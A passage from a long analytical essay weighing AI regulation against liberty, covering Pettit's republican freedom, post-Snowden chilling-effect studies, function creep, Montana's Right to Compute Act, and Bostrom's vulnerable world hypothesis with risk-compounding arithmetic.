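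It also needs to know how sure to be. Suppose the injector would reduce the boy's risk of dying by ten percentage points. If a life is worth $10 million, fetching it is worth $1 million when the story is true. When the story is a burglar's lie, suppose that going does $10,000 of harm. If q is the probability that the story is true, the robot should go when

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $10,000

This holds whenever q is above about 1%. But burglars would soon learn which stories worked, so q would fall if robots were too trusting.

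A maker that was liable for every violation might have to pay for the window if the robot broke in, and for the stolen goods if the story was false. It would probably owe nothing if the robot stayed outside, because American law seldom requires anyone to rescue a stranger. The company would therefore be safest if the robot refused even when the boy was obviously dying. Legislators could change this by excusing makers when a robot breaks in because of an apparent emergency, or by making them pay for unreasonable refusals.

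The case is harder if legislators have deliberately ruled out an exception. In 2001 the U.S. Supreme Court held that medical necessity was no defence to making or distributing marijuana under federal law. Suppose the woman asks the robot to fetch a banned drug for her husband, who will die without it. A law-following robot would refuse. If she could walk, she could fetch the drug herself and hope for a jury's mercy. With a broken hip she cannot, so the robot's refusal would prevent her from breaking the law even though nobody was watching her.

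An override would let her go ahead and answer for it afterwards. It would also help some burglars and drug dealers, which might be acceptable for the sake of saving people in her position. But the harm would be far too great if the override also let a robot help its owner make a deadly virus. Legislators could allow an override for most laws and deny it for a short list of catastrophic acts. Robots would then need a lock only against the acts on that list, though the lock would still have to withstand an owner's attempts to remove it.

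## When control of private machines becomes tyranny

If the owner of a robot can't break a lock on it, whoever controls the lock has power over the owner. According to Premise 3 (tyranny), a state with such power over everyone's machines would be authoritarian, either because of the power itself or because officials would abuse it. People who debate this often use "authoritarian", "totalitarian" and "tyrannical" interchangeably, though the words have different meanings.

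### Intrusive, authoritarian, totalitarian and tyrannical power

A power is intrusive if it covers matters that people normally keep private. Airport guards use an intrusive power when they open a suitcase, as do inspectors when they read a shopkeeper's accounts. But voters can change the laws that guards and inspectors work under, and people who are mistreated can go to court.

A government is authoritarian if people can't remove their rulers or effectively challenge what they do. The political scientist Juan Linz, who studied Franco's Spain, observed that such governments often leave much of private life alone as long as people stay out of politics. A totalitarian government, such as Stalin's, tries to control work, art, family and belief as well.

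Tyranny depends largely on how rulers use their power. Aristotle's tyrant rules alone and for his own benefit. John Locke defined tyranny more broadly, as the exercise of power beyond what anyone has a right to, and he thought both kings and assemblies could be guilty of it.

Suppose a government puts a scanner for forbidden AI in every laptop. This is intrusive whoever runs the scanner. The government is authoritarian if the officials in charge answer to nobody, totalitarian if they also look for forbidden opinions, and tyrannical if they use the scanner to ruin the president's rivals. The Stasi, which Togelius uses as a comparison, fits all four descriptions. But all of these governments could use the same scanner, so the technology shows only that the state is intrusive. Premise 3 also needs a claim about who would control it.

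The scale of the scanning may partly support that claim. A government that could read everyone's plans could break up an opposition party before its first meeting, leaving voters with nobody to replace the government. Ordinary searches don't have this effect, because the police can't search everyone. An intrusive power over the whole population can therefore make a government harder to remove, even if voters approved of the power at first.

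### Freedom under a switch that nobody uses

Suppose the state can shut down any laptop remotely but has never done so. People disagree about whether the owners have lost any freedom, because they disagree about what freedom is.

On an account that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. The laptop owners can still do everything they did before, so on that account they are as free as they were. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with them. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave still depends on his master's mood and would be wise to flatter him.

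Pettit calls this condition domination. On his account the laptop owners are already less free, because an official could cut them off tomorrow without having to answer for it. A journalist who knew this might soften their criticism of the official.

Pettit doesn't object to all interference. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. When he demands it at midnight, she refuses. She interferes with him, but on terms he set. Pettit thinks laws can work like this if citizens share control of them and can contest officials' decisions. A shut-off that required a public reason, a court order and the consent of several independent key-holders would subject people to much less domination than one that a minister could use alone. Pettit's account therefore supports Premise 3 for an unchecked power, even an unused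 one, but not for a power with good enough checks.

His account also applies to companies. Apple can already change every iPhone with an update. Its customers can't vote its managers out, but they can buy another phone, which limits Apple's power as long as other manufacturers behave differently.

Defenders of the older account say they can also explain what is wrong with the slave's position. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a dormant power reduces people's freedom to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. If a government has a 1% chance each year of using the switch against its critics, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If better checks cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the 30-year chance falls to about 0.3%. On this view, judging a dormant power requires estimating how likely abuse is.

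Pettit's account also has the problem that somebody always has the capacity to interfere. The philosopher Thomas Simpson points out that a large enough group of citizens could gang up on a minority under any constitution. An army could also go from house to house and seize every laptop. If the capacity alone made people unfree, nobody would ever have been free. A defender of Pettit can answer that the number of people who have to cooperate matters. Thousands of soldiers would have to obey an order to seize the laptops, whereas one official could send a shut-off command. Zittrain had the same worry about surveillance through software updates.

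If Pettit is right, control over private machines can be a serious loss of freedom before anyone abuses it. The claim that such control leads to abuse is a prediction, and there is some evidence on whether it is true.

### What people stopped reading after 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which showed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Because millions of people learned this at almost the same time, researchers could compare what people read before and after the news.

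Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that independent raters had rated for sensitivity. According to the study's abstract, on The Living Library, people became less likely to search for terms that they thought might get them into trouble with the U.S. government. The fall was about 5%, according to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017). StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described a "small but definite change" and said that claims on Twitter that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words wildly exaggerated it. It also reported that the change appeared only in the United States, whereas the abstract describes it as cross-national.

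Penney, in *Chilling Effects*, found a larger fall on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, by matching them to terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. People viewed these articles more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to the views afterwards:

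views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. The original monthly trend is b, the immediate change is c, and the change in the trend is d. Without the article on Hamas, b was about 41,000, c about −694,000 and d about −68,000. Views had been rising by 41,000 a month, then dropped at once by almost 25% and kept falling by 26,000 a month.

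Penney left out the Hamas article because wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 had sent huge numbers of readers to it. When he included it, the immediate drop was over 30% but the trend didn't change significantly. So his evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding one article, though he had a good reason to do so.

He also compared the articles with others that were unlikely to worry anyone.

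| Group of articles | Immediate drop in views |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Over 30% |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | Just under 25% |
| 30 of the most sensitive, adjusted for links between neighbouring months | 25% |
| Domestic security agencies, with the same adjustment | 7% (not statistically significant) |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views, Penney accepts that perhaps only ten percentage points of the drop had to do with surveillance. Even that may be too high, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew extra readers to articles on terrorism just before the disclosures, so some of the drop was probably a return to normal. The Signpost adds that the study counted only views on desktop computers, at a time when many readers were moving to phones. That could explain some of the later decline, although the articles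 on security agencies presumably lost desktop readers too, and their trend didn't change significantly.

Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the midpoint.

Surveillance may affect speech as well as reading. In 2013, the writers' organisation PEN surveyed more than 500 American writers, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Writers who felt strongly about it may have been more likely to answer. In a 2016 experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants of the NSA's monitoring and then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people who thought their opinion was unpopular less willing to comment,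 but mainly if they considered the monitoring justified.

These effects are real but modest, and nobody had threatened to punish the readers. A scanner inside a person's laptop would be harder to forget than a programme they had read about in the newspaper, so it might deter more people, though they might also get used to it.

What happened after Snowden's disclosures is some evidence against a slide into tyranny. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's mass collection of phone records was unlawful, and Congress ended it. But the agency had collected the records for years, and the public learned of it only because Snowden leaked documents he had promised to keep secret.

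### Function creep

Officials often use a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. This is called function creep, and it can happen without any plan to deceive the public. In Britain, the telecoms company BT built a system called Cleanfeed to block images of child abuse. In 2011 a judge ordered BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a website that helped people find pirated films. BT would hardly have built such a system just to protect film studios, but once it existed, blocking another website cost very little, so the studios could reasonably ask for it. A scanner for forbidden AI models would create the same temptation. A government might spend billions on it to prevent a catastrophe, and could then use it to search for leaked documents at almost no extra cost.

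Promises don't always prevent this. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from its Covid contact-tracing system only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations. After public anger, Parliament limited police use of the data to serious crimes such as murder and rape.

Function creep can do much greater harm when a frightened majority turns on a minority. In 1942 the U.S. Census Bureau gave the army detailed counts of where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the army force around 120,000 people from their homes into camps. The United States was a democracy with a constitution and independent courts, yet the Supreme Court upheld the policy.

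Newspapers rarely report on databases that officials use as promised, so we can't estimate from such cases how often function creep happens. The cases show that it happens in democracies, and that the new uses are usually ones many voters want. They are weaker evidence that function creep turns a democracy into a dictatorship.

### Controlled medicines and cocaine

Astral Codex Ten distinguishes the harm a rule does directly from the harm done by enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly harms people who enjoy cocaine. Enforcing the ban also led to raids on homes without warning, police searches of pedestrians, drug-sniffing dogs at airports, and Latin American cartels. Tracking a medicine like Xanax from the factory to the pharmacy has had nothing like these effects. A month's supply still costs about $14, though doctors have to fill in more forms and patients sometimes can't get their medicine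 when something goes wrong.

Alexander, the blog's writer, expects Plan A's similar rules for chips to have little effect on freedom too. He guesses that they would move the chip industry from roughly the middle of American industries to the top 5% for annoying regulation. His first estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert he asked estimated a move from the 20th to the 95th.

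Cocaine shows why the two kinds of rule have such different effects. American law puts it in the same category as the stimulant Adderall, and hospitals may use it as a local anaesthetic. Police raid homes to stop everyone else from selling and using the drug, not to enforce the hospitals' paperwork. A burglary victim calls the police, but the buyer and seller of cocaine both want the sale, so the police have to look for sales themselves, with informers and searches. Cocaine is also easy to hide, and people who want it for pleasure have no legal supplier.

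A register of AI chips is more like the paperwork, because the large owners have offices, lawyers and a lot to lose, and they can go on buying chips legally. But a ban on keeping an open-weight model at home would be much like the ban on cocaine, because no victim would call the police and the owner could hide the model on a memory card. The model ban would be even harder to enforce, because someone who shares a model keeps a copy, unlike a dealer who sells cocaine. A limit on training could also start out like the paperwork and become like the cocaine ban, if new methods let people do the forbidden training on a few cheap machines.

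Tracking medicines is undemanding partly because the authorities tolerate leaks. American students buy Adderall from classmates. Between 2006 and 2012, during an epidemic of overdoses, drug companies shipped about 76 billion pills of two opioid painkillers in the United States. The companies reported these shipments to the government, but officials let them continue. To stop every pill from being misused, officials would need to know what people did in their bathrooms. Alexander's comparison therefore supports chip rules that tolerate some leaks, but not rules that have to be perfect.

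Alexander also points out that American banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and few people call this dictatorship. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every intrusive rule is authoritarian. It is less comforting to someone who fears that such powers add up, since a government with access to both payments and AI conversations could learn more from the two together.

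### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what Plan A proposes, because it lets foreign inspectors into private factories. It has been in force since 1997 and covers nearly every country. Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts must declare them. Before the pandemic, inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visited more than 200 industrial sites a year. The host country usually gets two to five days' notice. A company can hide trade secrets from the inspectors if it can satisfy them in some other way that it is complying. If an American company refuses to let them in, officials need a warrant.

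Few people outside the chemical industry notice any of this, partly because the minimum amounts keep inspectors out of kitchens and school laboratories. But the minimum amounts can also let small groups avoid inspection. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995, before the convention came into force. Routine visits to declared factories would probably not have found its laboratory. Countries can demand a surprise inspection of any suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

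In one clear case of function creep, American prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, who had put irritating chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover. The lover suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014 because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault.

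The convention is good evidence that international inspections of private companies needn't lead to tyranny, but it is weaker evidence about data centres. Chemical inspectors leave after a few days, whereas Plan A's monitoring equipment would stay. Data centres, unlike chemical tanks, also hold people's private conversations.

### Whether governments would drop the safeguards

In the online debate about Plan A, Kokotajlo conceded that governments might drop its safeguards. But he said this counted against the other plans too, and he asked whether critics had their own proposal for stopping governments from becoming authoritarian. One participant answered that only a halt to nearly all AI progress would avoid the problem, because the people carrying out any other plan to spread power would always prefer a similar plan that let them keep the power for themselves. The participant asked why China,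 for instance, would agree to Plan A with zero data retention instead of Plan A without it. An alert public might force governments to keep the safeguards, but the participant considered this even less likely than a halt.

Alexander similarly worries that a less idealistic government could adopt Plan A's ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, without its requirement that companies publish their research, which spreads power.

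Kokotajlo replied to the participant that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that control shared by several governments, some of them democracies, would be much less bad than a single dictator. He agreed that advanced AI tends to concentrate power and that this will be very hard to resist. But he thought Plan A resists it about as well as any available plan, except perhaps a halt.

According to Astral Codex Ten, power would also concentrate without regulation. One company might win the AI race as Google won internet search, except that its AI would do most of the world's work and earn what workers now earn. Eventually its country's government would take an interest. The two might gradually merge, the government might seize the company, or the company might overthrow the government. Ordinary people would have little say in any of these cases.

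The argument about neighbouring plans proves too much as it stands. Every democratic constitution has a neighbour without elections, which many presidents would prefer, yet most presidents leave office when they lose. They leave partly because soldiers, judges and officials might refuse to help them stay. Suppose a ruler would gain G by dropping a safeguard, but would lose S if others resisted, and the chance of resistance is r. The ruler does better to keep the safeguard if

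r × S > G

If the loss would be ten times the gain, even an 11% chance of resistance is enough to deter someone from removing a safeguard. The safeguards most likely to last are therefore those whose removal somebody would notice and could punish.

That favours Plan A's limits on chips over its promises about privacy. Each side could enforce the chip limits by destroying the other's data centres. But if China started storing its citizens' conversations, the citizens might never know and the American government might not care.

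Engineers could design monitoring equipment that can record only fingerprints of data. A government then couldn't start reading conversations just by changing its policy. It would have to install new equipment, perhaps in front of foreign inspectors.

Kokotajlo is right that the danger isn't unique to Plan A, but some plans would leave a future dictator with more means of control than others. A government that can already shut down every AI chip could abuse that power as soon as it chose to, while a government without this ability might need years to build it. However, if a few companies are going to run most of the world's AI anyway, a dictator could take over those companies instead. Whether regulation makes tyranny more likely therefore depends largely on how concentrated control of AI would be without it.

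### Search warrants and protected speech

Courts might also keep control of machines from becoming tyranny. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2014 that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. To get one, they have to show a judge good reason to expect evidence of a crime, which they could not do for every laptop in the country.

In 2001, the Court held that federal agents had needed a warrant to aim a heat camera at a house to detect lamps for growing marijuana. A house full of busy graphics cards would also show up on such a camera, so the ruling probably prevents the police from driving around with one to look for home AI training.

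Scanners that reveal only violations might escape these rules. The Court has held that a trained dog sniffing luggage at an airport isn't a search, because the dog reveals only whether there are illegal drugs inside. A government could say the same about a scanner that reports only forbidden AI. But in 2013 the Court held that officers conducted a search when they brought a dog to someone's front porch. A scanner inside a laptop looks more like the dog on the porch, and its false alarms would also expose lawful activity.

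Businesses have less protection from searches than homes do. American inspectors can get warrants for routine workplace visits without suspecting anyone there. In a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, they may not need a warrant at all. Data centres are therefore legally, as well as technically, easier to inspect than homes.

In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to privacy by requiring the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt users' messages, since this would have weakened encryption for everyone. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, and had no intention of obeying. Courts can do little about a government that is already authoritarian, though they can restrain one that respects their rulings.

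In 2000, in a case about a professor who wanted to publish encryption programs, a US federal appeals court held that the right to free speech covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read. But in 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program to unlock DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A judge might use the same reasoning to uphold a ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A scientist who described a training method in an article would probably have a stronger case, which would make research harder to ban.

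Free-speech advocates want to extend this protection to AI models. *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the advocacy group FIRE, argues that developers express themselves when they choose training data and adjust a model's behaviour. This position is not settled law. Mike Masnick wrote a Techdirt post in July 2026 about xAI's lawsuit to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. He finds the tools repellent but considers the ban far too broad.

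### The right to compute

Togelius wanted governments to treat freedom to compute as part of freedom of speech. In April 2025, Montana became the first American state to pass a law along these lines. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local restrictions on owning or using computing tools for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe people's rights to property and free expression.

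The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public, which the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples, and says there may be others:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, has a plan for managing risks
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
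- preventing nuisances from data centres

An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature allowed restrictions only for interests "in public health or safety". Legislators removed those words, so the government can justify a restriction on more grounds. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* still quotes them as if they were in the law.

The supporters Barkley and Chinault say in *Right to compute explained* that a state would infringe the right if it told a family that its home server was too powerful to run without special approval. They add that the right wouldn't excuse anyone who used a computer to commit a crime. Judges haven't yet worked out much of what the test means, but its wording suggests how it would apply to some possible rules.

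| Rule | Would Montana's act prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A state licence to own a fast home computer | Probably, unless nothing milder would protect the public |
| A state order to put a scanner in every laptop | Probably, with the same exception |
| A county noise limit for data centres | Probably not |
| A state ban on using AI for fraud | No |
| A federal limit on AI chips | No |
| A phone maker's lock on unapproved programs | No |

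The act doesn't override federal law, so it wouldn't block Plan A if Congress adopted the plan. It protects only lawful purposes, and a state that banned training a model could argue that training was no longer a lawful purpose. If a court agreed, the act would protect very little. Montana's legislators could also repeal it or pass an exception. In practice, the act may restrain cities and state agencies more than the legislature.

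Other states have moved slowly. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment, which would have been harder for future legislators to undo than an ordinary law. A bill there with the same test as Montana's also did not become law, and legislators sent it for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Similar bills in Ohio and South Carolina were still pending in spring 2026.

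Even where such a law applies, it may not stop the kind of surveillance Togelius fears most. Suppose Montana wanted a scanner in every laptop and persuaded a court that anyone could build a weapon at home that would kill millions, that nothing except the scanner would prevent this, and that one missed case would be a disaster. These are Premises 1, 2 and 4 of the tyranny objection, and they would give the state a strong argument that the scanner was "demonstrably necessary". A lawyer for the laptop owners would do better to argue that the danger was smaller than the state claimed, or that limits on chip sales would be enough.

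## How much risk would justify how much control

To weigh a scanner in every laptop against a danger, a judge would need to know how large the danger was and how much of it the scanner would remove. Premise 4 (perfection) and Premise 5 (balance) both depend on those figures. It makes sense to test the two premises together, because stopping the last few violations usually takes the most money and restricts liberty the most.

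### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the kind of danger that would need near-perfect enforcement. It compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one through luck rather than care, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

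Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but in Bostrom's example a battery, some metal and some glass are enough. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it. A government might have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess why. After a few cities had been destroyed, it might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and paid informers. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, rival groups fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build any more of them.

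The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world's income that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

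- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they differ in how much it would help to watch private people.

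| Example | What goes wrong | Would watching private people help? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear weapons (Type 1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Yes, if officials could step in before an attack |
| Safe first strike (Type 2a) | Powerful states gain by attacking before their rivals do | Probably not, and it might make war worse |
| Worse global warming (Type 2b) | Very many people each do slight damage, which adds up | Seldom, since officials can hold polluters responsible later |
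| Surprising strangelets (Type 0) | A physics experiment that everyone thought safe destroys the planet | No |

Only nuclear weapons that were easy to make would create a strong case for controlling what people do at home. Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a, because a company might launch its AI before it was safe for fear of losing its lead to a more reckless rival. Scanning laptops would do little to prevent that. Governments would need an agreement covering a few large developers, which is roughly what Plan A proposes.

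A technology can count as Type 1 without being very easy to use. If five fairly skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom imagines what it would take to stop every such team. Everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones that cover every direction. He calls it a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

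He calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person a year, governments could watch the whole world for less than 1% of its income. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money, since it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. But using the tags that way would be function creep on a huge scale. The tag would also go further than any scanner inside a computer. Officials could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens, so encryption would not protect them.

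Bostrom's argument for the tag is conditional, though many readers take it for a proposal. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it doesn't. If it contains one of the easy kind, a general defence would need surveillance on something like this scale. That gives us a pro tanto reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He declines to say whether such surveillance would be desirable overall.

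He also lists several dangers. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone else. People who knew they were always being recorded might become bland and cautious. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would prove it wrong. But he only lists these dangers, on the grounds that they are already well known, so his paper can't settle Premise 5. The paper's opening summary for policymakers is blunter than the rest. It says that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to exist before the technology did, and a critic cited that summary as evidence that Bostrom was recommending surveillance.

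Bostrom's reason for starting early is that a surveillance system takes years to build. A laboratory could publish a result today, and a blogger could explain this afternoon how anyone might use it to kill millions. A government that started building then would be far too late. It could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever next controlled the system could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny, if it replaced a worse system that a frightened government would otherwise build in a crisis.

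### How small gaps add up

Suppose a million people can cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%. The yearly risk is therefore about 63%.

If the police stop 99% of attempts, the yearly risk falls to about 1%. That sounds like success, but it compounds to about 39% over 50 years. In general, if N is the number of capable people, p is each person's yearly chance of making an attempt, x is the share of attempts that the police fail to stop and T is the number of years, then

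risk of at least one catastrophe ≈ 1 − exp(−N × p × x × T)

The next table keeps p at one in a million and T at 50 years.

| Capable people | No enforcement | 90% stopped | 99% stopped | 99.99% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% | under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 99% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 39% |

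To keep the 50-year risk at 1%, the police would need to stop 99.98% of attempts by a million capable people, but only 80% of attempts by a thousand. Police forces might manage 80% with informers and ordinary warrants. Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible for something anyone can do on a gaming computer than for something that takes a rare skill or a data centre. The result depends more on which abilities reach private machines, and how soon, than on any likely improvement in policing.

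The formula assumes that every attacker is equally easy to stop. But the people who evade the police are probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to succeed. Stopping 99% of attempts might therefore remove much less than 99% of the danger.

### Harm that people can repair

When many people attempt harm each year, stopping most of them is very valuable if the harm can be repaired, but nearly useless if a single success would end civilisation. Suppose 100 million people are capable of ending civilisation and about 100 of them try each year. If the police stop 90%, ten attempts still get through, and civilisation almost certainly ends within the year. If each successful attempt instead does $1 billion of damage that people can repair, stopping 90% cuts the yearly damage from $100 billion to $10 billion.

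Many dangers lie between these. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be about 8,000 people today. Suppose each of them makes one attempt. The table shows the total deaths for different numbers of people killed per successful attack.

| Deaths per attack | None stopped (8,000 attacks) | 99% stopped (80 attacks) | 99.9% stopped (8 attacks) |
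|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | everyone | 80 million | 8 million |
| 10 million | everyone | 800 million | 80 million |
| 100 million | everyone | everyone | 800 million |
| 1 billion | everyone | everyone | everyone |

Bostrom's threshold, 15% of the world's population, is now about 1.2 billion deaths. Stopping 99% of attacks keeps the toll below that in two of the four cases, and stopping 99.9% does so in three. All of these outcomes would be horrifying, but 80 million deaths are far better than 8 billion, so even here imperfect enforcement still has value. Premise 4 is strictly true only if one attack can kill nearly everybody.

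Similar reasoning explains why Bostrom doesn't expect making people kinder to reduce the risk much. If some new weapon let an ordinary person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number might about as easily be ten million, a billion or everyone. Because that range is so wide, halving the number of would-be killers would remove only 5–10% of the risk.

### Whether enough people want to destroy the world

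One critic thinks Bostrom lumps very different people together. Most terrorists want something, such as territory or a change of government, so others can sometimes negotiate with them. Members of a cult that wants to end the world have nothing to negotiate about, but there are far fewer of them, and they may be less competent and less well connected. An attacker also needs motive, knowledge and materials all at once.

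That overlap could be tiny. If one person in a million has the motive and one in 10,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated, the world contains on average 0.8 people with both. The critic adds that it already seems possible to do terrible things, yet they don't happen. Bostrom can answer that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway, both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. His argument is about a technology that gives everyone the skill. If an AI model could do that, about 8,000 people would have both the motive and the skill.

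In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see a series of data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, as people often claim. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg also found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. He put nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle about level in lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

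The missing trend is a good reason to think the hypothesis less likely. It's less useful as a forecast, because a black ball would be a sudden break in the trend, as easy nuclear weapons would have been in 1933. One of Hanson's readers also pointed out that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. People who download an open-weight model don't pay what it cost to train, either.

Hanson worries more broadly that "bad cases make bad law". People can imagine extreme, unlikely disasters that more government would prevent, and others that it would cause, and it's very hard to weigh them against each other. He thinks governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the response to the nanotechnology scare.

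### Whether defences would be enough

Another critic argues that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes. Vaccines, masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from an engineered virus without surveillance. Even easy nuclear weapons might be survivable if people lived very far apart. The critic also thinks that faster progress can be safer. If an urn holds only two balls, a plague and its vaccine, inventors who draw one at a time get the plague first half the time, while inventors who draw both together always have the vaccine.

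But one reader replied that inventing a vaccine isn't the same as vaccinating people. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, yet most people who got a dose had to wait until 2021. A defence also has to work everywhere and all the time, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. The critic answered that cost decides the matter. If infecting each victim costs an attacker $5, a vaccine at $1 a dose might be cheap enough to count as an antidote.

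Another reader objected that this changes the subject, because Bostrom is discussing a technology that devastates civilisation by default and has therefore already assumed that the available defences fail. The critic replied that surveillance then becomes necessary by definition, which doesn't help a government decide whether to start building it. Bostrom's conclusion does follow from his assumption, but a legislature facing a real technology would have to find out whether the assumption was true.

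In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković says he thinks Bostrom treats invention too much like a lottery. He wants researchers to map which technologies depend on which others, so that they can find the black balls before anyone draws them. A good mechanic, he says, doesn't know every part of a car but knows which ones tend to fail. If such a map were possible, governments could control a few dangerous branches and leave everything else alone. He admits that it would be difficult, and people have been very bad at this kind of prediction. Bostrom would use any available clues in much the same way, to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

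### Governments that cause the catastrophe

The critic who hoped for antidotes also argues that a world surveillance state would be a catastrophic risk. To prevent disasters for centuries, it would have to stay in power that long, so it would have reasons to crush opponents, blame unpopular minorities and suppress any invention that might create a rival. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom mentions that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons in case somebody tried to build their own. If 15% of the world's people resisted and the state killed them, it would have caused devastation on the scale it was supposed to prevent.

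The critic adds that governments often have the power to solve a problem and don't use it. Many subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because the people who benefit are organised and everyone else hardly notices the cost. A stronger government might pay larger subsidies instead of ending them.

One reply was that surveillance could be temporary and cover only certain activities. The critic asked how anyone would take the power back. Another reader thought that a state with very advanced AI would not need to kill its opponents, since they could not threaten it. Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote, but also notes that murderous rulers are now restrained by the risk of revolt and the need for workers, and that AI police and robot workers would remove both restraints. The critic's argument about incentives is more convincing than the 15% figure, which is a guess.

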